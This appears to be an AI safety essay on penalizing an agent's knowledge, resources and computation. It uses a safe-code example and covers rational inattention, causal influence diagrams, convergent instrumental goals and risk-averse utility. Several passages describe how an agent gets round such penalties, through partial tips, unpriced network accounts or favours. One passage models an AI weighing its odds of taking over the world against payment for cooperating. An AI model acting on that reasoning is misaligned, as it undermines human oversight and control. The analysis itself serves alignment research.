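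Suppose the agent can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay the same. If it isn't, the gamble offers five million with probability 10/11 and is worth 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65, so the agent will take it. If the agent looks, it will therefore end up with the gamble whenever the two options differ. Before looking, it considers the gamble the worse option, so it would pay a little not to find out.

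Critics say this proves the preferences irrational, since a cunning bookmaker could charge the agent to withhold information from it. Ahmed and Salow list several replies, including that no such bookmakers exist, but don't take a side. They argue that the theorem depends on a disputed axiom of rational choice, so it is less obvious than it appears.

### Evidence the agent may misread

If the agent knows that one slip in ten is wrong, it can allow for that, and the theorem applies as usual. But it can't allow for mistakes in its own updating in the same way.

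Suppose the agent remembers a code and is 95% confident that it is right. The slip shows the correct code, but the agent expects a 10% chance that it will misread the slip and then trust the misreading completely. Reading the slip is worth 90 and relying on memory is worth 95, so the agent should not read it. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that agents have good reasons to be uncertain about how they will update, and that this uncertainty can rationally require them to refuse free and relevant information.

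Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the agent updates perfectly. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and the agent can see where the hand points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers two bets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking, the agent values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. After looking, two of the three remaining positions are even, so the agent values the even bet at about 67 cents, buys it and loses. Wherever the hand points, the agent buys the losing bet, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

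The agent can't use the fact that it has learned "52, 53 or 54" to work out that the hand is at 53, because it can't tell exactly which three positions its evidence leaves open. If it could, it would be able to see the hand perfectly. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the possible results exclude one another, and here they overlap.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can have evidence without knowing what it is. The example also depends on the agent spreading its confidence fairly evenly. If it gives the middle position a probability of at least one half, looking no longer leads it into losing bets.

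### Infinitely many results

In ordinary probability theory, the whole numbers can't all be equally likely. Their probabilities must add up to one, but the total would be infinite if each had the same positive probability and zero if each had probability zero. Some theorists allow probabilities that need to add up only over finitely many alternatives. Under these merely finitely additive probabilities, every whole number can have probability zero while the whole collection has probability one. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld pointed out in 2008 that an agent with such beliefs may prefer not to learn.

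Suppose someone picks two whole numbers in this way, and a 60-cent bet pays a dollar if the second is larger. The agent thinks either number is equally likely to be larger, so it declines. If it learns the first number before deciding, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many whole numbers are smaller than the first, however large it is. The agent then buys the bet. It knows in advance that it will do this whatever the first number is, so given its current beliefs, looking will cost it 10 cents on average.

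The faulty step is summing P(s, e) over all the results to get P(s), which needn't work when there are infinitely many results. This exception matters little in practice, because the safe has 1,000 codes and a digital agent has finitely many possible sensor readings over any fixed period.

### Using an answer without learning it

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality, which survives both of their counterexamples. Under Conditionality, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. If the agent can choose between acts a and b, making the choice depend on a yes-or-no question gives it four options: a either way, b either way, a if yes and b if no, or b if yes and a if no. The first two are the original options, so the best of the four can't be worse than the best of those two. This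 argument requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently. Good's theorem follows if observations always answer a definite question and learning the answer always leads the agent to do what it would have planned.

The agent never has to learn the answer. Ahmed and Salow's example is a computer that places a bet according to some fact its user never discovers. At the safe, the agent could set up a scanner that reads the slip and a motor that turns the dial. The agent's expected prize would rise from 0.1 to 100, even though it would never know the code.

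If a designer penalized only the agent's knowledge, the agent would therefore have the same incentive as before, except that it would now seek scanners. Measuring V* from the agent's beliefs works better here, because the measure rises by 99.9 whether the agent reads the slip or gets a working scanner.

### Could a designer build an agent that is indifferent to learning?

Most of these exceptions make an agent avoid information only in special circumstances and leave its ordinary interest in information intact, so they don't show how to build an agent with no interest in learning. The gamma-maximin agent refuses to find out which urn the marble comes from, but it will read the slip, because its probabilities for the code are precise and the slip reveals the code. The agent that squares its probabilities is even keener to read the slip than a normal agent, because it values a blind guess at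 only 0.0001 and knowing the code at 100.

Making an agent doubt its own reading could work in principle. But an agent starting from a blind guess would prefer to leave the slip alone only if it expected to misread it more than 99.9% of the time, and an agent that bad at reading would be useless for anything else. A camera and a vigilant owner would leave the agent's abilities intact, but they are an outside restriction of the kind Yudkowsky warned about, and they give the agent a new reason to find out whether the camera works.

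Bradley and Steele's permissive rule comes closest. Suppose an agent has no idea how reliable the slip is, so it allows every probability from 0 to 1 that the slip is right. Following the slip is worth anything from 0 to 100, and a blind guess is worth 0.1. Neither clearly beats the other, so the rule permits both, and a designer could add a tie-breaker in favour of not looking. This agent would leave the slip in the drawer without any penalty. It would also ignore every other source whose reliability it didn't know, including a smoke alarm it had never tested.

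The theorem lets us calculate the loss from such indifference. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer that passes up free information loses L − N on average, which is the whole value of that information. For the safe this loss is 99.9, and the designer may be glad to accept it. Accepting it is harder when the information would keep the agent from doing harm. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of meeting someone around each corner, and it loses 1,000 units of utility if it collides with them and 1 if it stops. If it looks, it stops only when someone is there and loses 0.01 on average. If it doesn't look, its best policy is to stop at every corner, which loses 1 each time.

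A designer could avoid this by cancelling the value of particular facts. If reading the slip incurs a penalty of exactly 99.9, the agent is indifferent to the slip and still looks around corners. But the designer has to calculate L − N separately for each fact, from the prize, the acts available and what the agent already believes. If the penalty is slightly too low, the agent opens the drawer, and if it is slightly too high, the agent has a reason to look away from a slip left on the desk.

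## Putting a price on knowledge

No designer has time to work out and cancel the value of every fact. A fixed penalty per bit, whatever the bit is about, would be much simpler, and economists already have a theory of agents that face one.

The theory measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) · log₂ p(x)

When M answers are equally likely, this is log₂ M, so an agent that doesn't know the code of the safe is missing log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. Empowerment uses mutual information to measure how much the agent affects the world. Here it measures how much the agent learns about the world, as the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y:

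I(X; Y) = H(X) − E[H(X | Y)]

### Two formulas

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people as if a communication line of limited capacity connected what they could observe to what they do. They have far more information available than they can use, so they choose what to attend to. Sims put a hard cap on the number of bits. The version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, treat as the benchmark has a price λ per bit instead, and the agent maximizes

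E[U(y, x)] − λ · I(y; x)

where x is the state of the world, y is the agent's action and U is its utility.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reached a similar trade-off by borrowing the mathematics of free energy from physics. In the notation used here, the formula in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) is

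F = Σ_y P(y) · U(y) − (1/α) · Σ_y P(y) · log[P(y)/Q(y)]

Q gives the agent's probability of choosing each action before it deliberates, and P gives the probabilities afterwards. The constant α converts between bits and utility, so 1/α plays the same role as λ. The penalty term comes from a model of search. An agent that draws codes at random until it finds the right one needs 1,000 draws on average, and the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of that number, which is again 9.97 bits.

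The formulas differ for an agent that always dials 417 because it prefers that number. It has learned nothing, so I(y; x) is zero and the first formula gives it no penalty. The second, with Q spread evenly over the codes, penalizes it for all 9.97 bits, because that formula penalizes settling on a choice whether or not the agent has evidence for it.

The first formula also has a gap, because it counts only information that affects the agent's action. That makes sense for an economist's ideal buyer. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, proves that such a buyer never pays to distinguish two situations in which it would act the same way. But a software agent could read the slip and remember the code without using it, and the formula would impose no penalty. To penalize the knowledge itself, a designer has to replace y with the agent's beliefs.

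### What each bit is worth

Reading the whole slip gives the agent 9.97 bits and raises its expected prize by 99.9, so the agent does not read it if the price per bit is above 99.9/9.97, or about 10.02. The last column below gives this threshold for other facts. The parcel label belongs to a second, harmless job, in which the agent earns 20 for posting the right one of 16 equally likely parcels.

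| What the agent could learn | Bits | Gain in expected reward | Price per bit above which it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code is even | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whether the code is 417 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| First digit | 3.32 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Second digit, knowing the first | 3.32 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Third digit, knowing the other two | 3.32 | 90 | 27.1 |
| Whole code | 9.97 | 99.9 | 10.02 |
| Parcel label | 4 | 18.75 | 4.7 |

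The first and third digits carry the same number of bits, but the third is worth a hundred times as much. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, warned economists about a related mistake. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial, ask a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see if it's raining. Each gives one bit if its two answers are equally likely, but Sims thinks counting bits doesn't help decide which to do.

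Like a fixed penalty per slip, a price per bit can stop an agent that considers one digit at a time without stopping a planner. At 1 per bit, each digit costs 3.32, more than the 0.9 that the first is worth by itself. A planner still buys all three, because the first digit raises the value of its position from 0.1 to 100 − 6.64 = 93.36, after subtracting the price of the other two. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) gives the general rule that the utility of an early step is the value of the later steps minus their information costs.

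The planner can't lower the total charge by learning the code one digit at a time. Three digits at about 3.32 bits each come to 9.97 bits, the same as the whole code, and Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that this property distinguishes entropy from other reasonable cost functions. But a price that deters the planner from learning the code at the start can stop deterring it later. At 12 per bit, the planner learns none of the digits. If the owner then mentions the first digit, the other two are worth 99 for 6.64 bits, or 14.9 per bit, which is more than the price, so the planner learns them.

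### Buying half an answer

The threshold of 10.02 assumes that the agent must read the whole slip or none of it. Rational inattention allows an agent to buy unreliable information too, such as a tip that names the right code half the time and a random wrong one otherwise. When all the options look alike beforehand, as the codes do, Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy picks each option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/λ), with information in natural units. With the price p in bits, the agent opens the safe with probability

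2^(100/p) / (2^(100/p) + 999)

| Price per bit | All-or-nothing reader | Bits bought by an agent that can choose any tip | Its chance of opening the safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | reads the slip | 9.95 | 99.9% |
| 10 | reads the slip | 4.05 | 50.6% |
| 12 | guesses | 1.63 | 24.4% |
| 20 | guesses | 0.11 | 3.1% |
| 50 | guesses | 0.004 | 0.4% |

With a penalty of 12 per bit, a designer who tested it with a slip in a drawer would think it worked, but an agent that could buy tips would still open the safe about one time in four. No finite penalty per bit reduces that chance to 0.1%.

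Whether an agent can get such tips depends on its surroundings. Maćkowiak and colleagues give Sims's example of an oil prospector, who can learn more only by drilling a test well. Reading the slip is similarly all or nothing, but an agent that can write programs could write one that reads the slip and reports the true code only some of the time. Entropy is also a poor measure of how hard some observations are. People find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, although each comparison answers one yes-or-no question.

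A cap on bits has the same weakness. Five yes-or-no answers narrow the possible codes to about 31 and give the agent a 3.2% chance of picking the right one. A tip that names the right code 60% of the time also carries about five bits, but it gives the agent a 60% chance.

One advantage of the cap over the price is that it limits how much information the agent can acquire, however large the prize. An agent penalized per bit will acquire more when the prize is larger. But an agent with a cap will still use its whole allowance on whatever is worth most to it, which may be the safe.

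### The cost to ordinary work

A price of 10.1 per bit stops the all-or-nothing reader from reading the slip. But the parcel label then costs 40.4, more than the 20 the agent can earn, so the agent posts a parcel at random and gets it wrong 15 times out of 16. If the designer lowers the price to 4 so that the agent reads the label, the code on the slip costs only 39.9, and the agent reads that too. No single price allows the label and blocks the slip, because a price rules out the facts worth least per bit, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones.

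The delivery robot that risks a collision at every corner happens to do better. A 1% chance of meeting someone is only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, and looking is worth 0.99, or about 12.2 per bit, so the robot still looks at a price of 10.1 per bit. If the safe held 200 instead of 100, the designer would need a price of about 20, and the robot would stop looking.

### Excluding one subject

One remedy is to penalize the agent only for information about the code. With a penalty of 20 per bit about the code and none for other information, the agent reads the label, looks around corners and leaves the slip in the drawer. However, the designer has to specify the protected subject in advance, and the agent may be able to infer the protected information from facts it is allowed to know.

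*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a more ambitious version. The AI would not model some part of reality, or would model it only in a deliberately restricted way, and it would not want to change this even if it could rewrite itself. The main example is an AI that doesn't model human minds in detail. One reason for this restriction is to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers. Another is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

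Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such a thing, and he expected trouble because most facts are linked to many others. An AI that was excellent at predicting everything except the contents of your basement might build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1.

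He conceded that a partial exclusion might be good enough. Someone who wants an AI not to model people too closely has a practical reason, which may not require the AI to know nothing about people while predicting everything else perfectly. But even a partial exclusion could make an AI unrepresentative. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses keeping a test system away from human science fiction, and objects that a system that can't go to the library is a poor model for safety techniques that have to work more widely.

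### Diagrams that show what an agent would want to know

Before penalizing an agent for knowing something, a designer can check whether the agent has any reason to want that knowledge. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which join variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision and at least one is its utility. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent sees that variable before choosing.

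In their example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. A chain of arrows runs from race to high school to education to the actual grade to accuracy, which is the model's utility. The model's decision is the predicted grade, which also has an arrow to accuracy. The model's inputs are the applicant's high school and gender, so each has an arrow to the predicted grade. Gender has no other arrows, because the example assumes that it doesn't affect grades.

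To test whether the agent would benefit from knowing a variable, one adds an arrow from that variable to the decision, if none exists, and looks for an open path from the variable to the utility that the decision affects, treating the decision and everything else the agent sees as known. A known variable blocks a path that passes through it, except where two arrows on the path point into it. There, the path is blocked unless the variable they point into, or something it affects, is known. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that if every path is blocked, the tested variable is worth nothing to the agent, whatever numbers the designer puts into the diagram. They also prove for these diagrams that if a path is open, some choice of numbers makes the tested variable valuable.

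Gender fails the test, so knowing it would not help the model. Race fails too, because it affects the grade only through high school, which the model already observes. The model's predictions still vary with race, because they depend on the high school. An agent's behavior can therefore depend on a variable that the agent has no reason to observe. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) treats the incentive to respond to a variable as separate from the incentive to observe it.

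Suppose the university hides the high school from the model to stop this. The predictions no longer respond to race, but the path from race to the grade is now open, so knowing race would now help the model predict the grade. A designer who blocks one source of information may give the agent a reason to look for another.

### Removing the reason to look

The diagram for the safe has arrows from the code to the slip, from the code to the prize and from the agent's guess to the prize. The path from the slip back to the code and on to the prize is open, so the slip is worth reading. Locking the drawer leaves that path open, and so does a penalty on reading, because the agent's objective still includes the prize and the prize still depends on the code. The diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, so the designer can't use it to check whether the penalty is large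 enough.

The designer could instead change what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose the owner gives the agent a number and rewards it for dialling that number, whether or not the safe opens. The reward now depends only on the number given and the number dialled, both of which the agent already knows, so reading the slip is worth exactly zero. This remains true even if the safe holds 10,000, so the designer has no price to recalculate. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a system that recommends posts and might manipulate its users into clicking more. They would reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the benefit of changing the user's opinions.

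Removing the incentive has drawbacks. The agent no longer has a stake in whether the owner's number is right, so it won't point out a mistake. It also has no reason to avoid the slip and may read one lying on the desk, whereas an agent penalized 20 per bit has a reason to look away. A designer who needs the agent to stay ignorant might therefore also want a penalty. A small one would be enough, because it would not have to outweigh a prize.

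The change is hardest to make for an agent with many jobs. Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires the designer to know the causal relationships, and that diagrams don't work well when those relationships change over time. If the owner later asks the same agent to reset a burglar alarm that uses the same code, and rewards it for succeeding, knowing the code becomes useful to the agent again.

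## Money, hardware and access as measures of capability

Resources are easier to price than knowledge, because many of them already have prices. Banks record payments, cloud providers bill for the machines they rent out, and an administrator can list an agent's accounts and permissions. The simplest measure multiplies the amount of each resource by a weight and adds up the results:

C = Σ_k w_k · n_k

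Here n_k is how much of resource k the agent holds and w_k is that resource's weight. Processing time is separate, because an agent uses it up instead of holding it. The penalty is β times the increase in C over the baseline. A designer can calculate C from logs after every action, without searching over policies or modelling the agent's beliefs.

Suppose the agent at the safe can buy extra attempts for a negligible sum. If it tries a new code each time, 100 attempts give it a 0.1 chance of opening the safe, and each attempt adds 0.1 to the expected prize. If the agent has to buy all its attempts in advance, a penalty just above 0.1 per attempt stops it from buying any. If it can buy another after each failure, it stops buying when the safe opens and on average needs only about half of the attempts, so the penalty has to be above 0.2.

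### Regions the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that gathers resources from parts of the world it has no preferences about. Their world consists of separate regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use them up, return them or produce new ones. A resource can be energy or matter, or a technology that makes other actions possible. The agent's utility depends on the final state s_i of each region i:

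U = Σ_i U_i(s_i)

The agent is indifferent to a region if U_i is the same whatever state the region ends in. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that returns everything it uses at each step and at some step produces something new.

Their first theorem concerns a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent. If some best plan leaves enough resources spare for the cheap lunch, then at least one best plan gathers resources there, though other best plans may leave the region alone. The second theorem adds the assumption that the new resources make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Every best plan then gathers resources from the region, since a plan that doesn't can't achieve the better outcome and gains nothing by leaving the region alone. The third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Every best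 plan still gathers resources there if the improvement elsewhere matters more to the agent than any difference in the region's state could.

Suppose the agent at the safe has no attempts left, and a coin in a jar next door would buy one. The model has no uncertainty, so the agent picks the best plan as if it knew the code. This makes the coin worth 100, and the agent takes it as long as it values leaving the jar full at less than 100. The same coin would be worth 0.1 to an agent that doesn't know the code.

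The model also leaves out most of the downsides that Gallow emphasized. The agent acts in every region at every step and cares only about the final state, so gathering resources never takes time away from anything else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since they take energy to build and make up for it later, but the formal definition excludes any plan that uses up energy at any step.

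"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" claims that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, but its theorems guarantee only one resource-producing action per region. The paper's better evidence for the stronger claim is a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for a unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, every best plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region it doesn't care about. This happens because the agent always has another use for energy. An agent that needed only a fixed amount would have no reason in this model to take more.

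In all these proofs, extra resources can never hurt the agent, because they only add to what it can do and its utility doesn't depend on what it holds. A penalty on C makes its utility depend on what it holds, but the agent will leave the coin in the jar only if the penalty for taking it is at least as large as the coin's value.

### Capability without holdings

A penalty on C also has no effect on capability that C doesn't count. Ninety-nine extra attempts raise the agent's chance of opening the safe to 0.1. Borrowing a key that fits one safe in ten would do the same, and so would calling in a favour from a locksmith who succeeds one time in ten. Neither the key nor the favour adds to what the agent owns. A designer could add loans to the count, but not favours, because nobody records them.

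Checking an agent's balance can also miss money it has earned. If the agent earns 50 and spends it before the next reading, it appears to have gained nothing. The designer could count all the money the agent receives instead, but then an agent running a shop would be penalized for every payment it takes on the owner's behalf.

The count is also a poor measure of what a resource is worth to a particular agent. A hundred attempts give a 0.1 chance of opening the safe, and knowing the first digit of the code gives a 0.01 chance with a single attempt. An agent with both is certain to open it, because only 100 codes are left. Going from one attempt to 100 therefore adds 0.099 to the chance of success for an agent that doesn't know the digit and 0.99 for one that does, but C rises by the same amount for both.

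### Exchange rates

Adding different resources together requires an exchange rate between them. Suppose the agent has three ways to raise its chance of winning to 0.1, each of which adds 9.9 to the expected prize. It could buy attempts, buy a graphics card with a one-in-ten chance of decrypting the note that contains the code, or get an account on the owner's home network, where it has a one-in-ten chance of finding the code.

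| What the agent acquires | Penalty under the designer's weights | Gain after penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99 attempts, at 0.2 each | 19.8 | −9.9 |
| A graphics card | 12 | −2.1 |
| A network account | 5 | 4.9 |

The agent gets the account, which gives it the same chance of opening the safe as buying the card would have, and may also let it read the owner's email. The designer can start from market prices for attempts and graphics cards, but most accounts and permissions have no market price, and what they allow varies enormously. For example, one administrator account may be able to create a thousand ordinary ones.

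If the designer raises the weight on the account to 12, the agent leaves it alone, but it also refuses an account it needs for a harmless job worth 8. The weights would avoid steering the agent towards one kind of resource only if they matched what each resource lets the agent achieve in its present situation. Calculating that means calculating attainable utility, which the designer hoped to avoid by counting resources.

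### The paperclip as a unit

Turner's small reference action, making one paperclip with a tiny amount of energy, can serve as a common unit. At each step the agent calculates how much making the paperclip would change its attainable utilities, and the result is the ImpactUnit. Leaving aside some refinements, the agent maximizes

u − Σ Penalty(action) / (N · ImpactUnit)

where u is its utility for the task, between 0 and 1, and N is its budget.

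This example uses the two auxiliary goals from earlier, "safe open" and "safe closed", and assumes that making a paperclip changes attainable utility by 0.0001 on average. The 99 attempts, the borrowed key and the locksmith's favour each add 0.099 for "safe open" and nothing for "safe closed", an average of 0.0495. Each therefore counts as much as making 495 paperclips, whether or not the agent holds anything. Reading the code counts as much as making 4,995. With a budget of 1,000, reading it incurs a penalty of 4.995, more than any task can be worth to the agent.

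The rate still depends on the auxiliary goals. If the designer adds 98 goals that depend on energy but have nothing to do with the safe, the average for the paperclip may stay at 0.0001 while the average for the attempts falls to 0.00099. The attempts then count as about 10 paperclips instead of 495. The unit sets the overall scale of the penalty but doesn't determine which abilities matter.

An agent would benefit from a larger unit because the impact of its other actions would then count for less. Turner therefore gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit, and sets the unit to the smallest non-zero value calculated so far. In case the paperclip has an unusually large impact, he suggests using the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions. If the unit is zero, every action except doing nothing gets a penalty of 1.01, and the agent stops. The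 designer still has to choose N. Turner would start with a small value and increase it slowly until the agent is useful, but he admits that nobody knows beforehand which new plans the next increase will allow.

### Valuing each extra dollar less

A different approach changes how much the agent values resources instead of penalizing it for having them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to approximate the utility function

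u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α = 0.01, an agent's first $100 adds 0.632 to its utility. Once it has $1,000, another $100 adds only 0.00003.

Suppose this agent can have $40 for certain or flip a coin for $100. To the agent, the flip is worth half of 0.632, or 0.316, and the certain $40 is worth 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.330. The agent therefore takes the $40, although the flip pays $50 on average. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that it would value the flip about as much as a certain $38.

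The proposal is meant for AI systems whose goals turn out wrong. Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world and a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise if it cooperates. If it valued every dollar equally, they would have to offer it about 98% of what it could seize. On the curve, they need an offer x for which

0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

and $394 is enough. Forethought puts this at about ten cents a day.

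The exact value of α matters little. If it is 10,000 times smaller, the agent is nearly risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000, and the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. But if α is much larger, above about 0.07, the agent prefers a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating.

The agent always prefers more to less, so this curve does not penalize capability. If the agent keeps whatever is in the safe, it still reads the slip, because reading it raises expected utility from 0.0006 to 0.632 without any risk. Forethought accepts that an AI with no interest in resources might be better. But Forethought expects that interest to be hard to prevent, because resources help with almost any goal and many training tasks require an AI to acquire them, so it proposes shaping the interest instead.

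But the curve could make a capability penalty easier to set. If the safe held $10,000 instead of $100, an agent that valued every dollar equally would need a penalty a hundred times larger to stop it from reading the slip. With the curve, the value of reading the slip rises only from 0.63 to 0.999, so a penalty of 1 is enough however much the safe holds.

This works only if the agent can't fall into debt, because the curve limits how high utility can go but not how low. Owing $500 has a utility of about −147. If the agent has a 1% chance of owing that much, an extra $100 is worth 1.56 to it instead of 0.63, so a penalty of 1 no longer stops it from reading the slip. Without a separate penalty, such background risks wouldn't affect the agent's choices between gambles, because they multiply every difference in utility by the same factor. Forethought considers this one of the curve's main advantages,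 since trainers can work out the right choice without knowing how rich the agent thinks it is. Adding a fixed penalty loses this advantage, because the penalty isn't multiplied by that factor.

Payment also stops working if the agent is too confident that it could take over. If it sees a 52% chance of successful takeover and a 51% chance of being paid, no offer is large enough. Forethought expects extremely powerful systems to be this confident, and hopes to make deals with earlier ones.

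In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argued that people might prefer risk-seeking AIs, because a failed takeover attempt would warn everyone. The reply was that AIs would attempt a takeover only if they had a real chance of success, and that risk-averse AIs could reveal bad goals more safely through what they bought with a small payment.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could train the preference reliably, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. With the best methods, the model chose the safe option about 70% of the time, up from 2%. The researchers consider this too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

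Dhoot and colleagues instead trained models to behave as if they had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. When the question format changed, their best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On two Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model trained on the character was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion. Both teams used the same benchmark of hypothetical choices, which gives little evidence about how models would behave with real money.

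## Charging for computation

An agent can also gain a capability just by thinking. Suppose the agent at the safe already has an encrypted note containing the code and knows how the owner encrypted it, but needs a million steps of computation to recover the code. It will observe nothing new while it works. The note and the encryption method already determine the code, much as the rules of arithmetic determine the millionth prime number.

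Good's theorem doesn't account for this work. It assumes that the agent's probabilities obey the usual rules, which give probability 1 to every logical consequence of what the agent is certain of. Such an agent, which philosophers call logically omniscient, would know the code as soon as it had the note. Its V* would be 100 before and after decryption, so decrypting would be worth nothing. A real agent has to decrypt the note, and until it does, it can only guess the code, with an expected value of 0.1.

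Skyrms's version of the theorem can cover thinking, but only when there is no charge for it. To work out the effect of a charge, we need a theory that applies one to each thought.

### The value of a thought

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed such a theory in the early 1990s. They treated each computation as an action that the agent can take or skip. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) restates their definition. The value of a computation c in belief state b is how much the agent can expect its decision to improve if it performs c and then continues optimally, less the cost of c:

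VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − cost(c)

When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts.

If we treat the whole decryption as one computation, it raises the expected prize from 0.1 to 100. With a charge of k per step, its net value is 99.9 − 1,000,000 · k, so any charge above about 0.0001 per step deters the agent from decrypting the note.

Like a charge per bit, this charge also discourages harmless work. Suppose the agent could spend 500,000 steps planning a delivery route that saves 20. The saving is only 0.00004 per step, so a charge high enough to stop the agent from decrypting the note would also stop it from planning the route.

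The charge needed also depends on how much work remains. If someone else has already done 900,000 of the million steps, the last 100,000 are still worth 99.9, so the charge must be about 0.001 per step to stop the agent from finishing.

### Deciding whether to think

To calculate the value of a computation, the agent has to estimate how much the computation will help, which also takes computation. Deciding whether the estimate is worth making takes more, and so on without end. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that an agent can choose its computations optimally at one level only by doing a great deal of computation at the level above. Many roughly chosen computations often give better results than one chosen optimally.

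The usual way to stop the regress is to assume that the next computation will be the last. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the resulting formula, here in simpler notation:

VOC₁(c, b) = E[value of acting on b′] − value of acting on b − cost(c)

where b′ is the agent's belief state after the computation. This rule is optimal if each further computation helps less than the one before. Otherwise the agent thinks too little.

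Decryption is an extreme case of thinking too little. The first of the million steps doesn't change the agent's best guess, so VOC₁ is negative for any positive charge and the agent never starts. But this depends on what counts as one computation. If "run the decryption program" is a single option, the one-step agent values it just as a planner would.

Suppose instead that the agent can try a million keys, at one step each, and will recognise the right one when it finds it. Trying the first key has an expected value of 99.9/1,000,000, so a one-step agent starts searching if the charge per step is below about 0.0001. A planner takes into account that the search will need about half a million steps on average, so it starts if the charge is below about 0.0002. A designer who set the charge by testing a one-step agent would set it at about half the level needed to stop a planner from searching.

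In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), an agent has to pause to think, and it assumes that it will never think again after this pause. Algorithms built on this one-step assumption still performed well in the experiments. A compromise is to consider all the thinking the agent could do about one action and compare that action with the expected value of its best alternative. *Learning to select computations* describes this as more accurate than looking one step ahead, but much harder to scale up.

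### When other agents also pay to think

Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, extended the idea to several agents. Each player chooses a machine, meaning a program that will play for it, and its utility depends on everyone's actions and on the complexity of everyone's machines. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) sets this out as a list of players, the machines they may choose, their private information and its probabilities, and a complexity function and utility function for each player. If complexity means running time, as *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) suggests it might, a compute penalty is a simple case:

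u = prize − k · running time

A charge of this kind can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Halpern and Pass show this with an example similar to rock-paper-scissors, where the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose choosing at random takes a little more computation than always playing the same move. Against a random opponent, always playing rock does equally well and incurs a smaller charge, so neither player has a reason to randomize. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching. An agent that guards a safe by varying its patrols could similarly reduce its charge by patrolling predictably.

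### Charging reasoning models by the token

Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. Longer chains contain more tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and so use more computation. Since 2025, researchers have published many training methods in which the reward depends partly on length.

Researchers developed these penalties to save money and time, not for safety. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, cite inference costs, response times and carbon emissions. The aim is to keep the model as capable as possible, nearly the opposite of a capability penalty's aim. Still, these experiments are good evidence of how penalizing computation affects a trained network.

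*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes one of the simplest versions. A correct answer earns 1 − γ · length and a wrong answer earns 0. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a version that charges for wrong answers as well:

reward = 1[correct] − 0.005 · length

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, shortened its answers to school mathematics problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, while its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By this formula its average reward rose from about 0.147 to 0.209. The model lost a third of its accuracy because the objective made that worthwhile.

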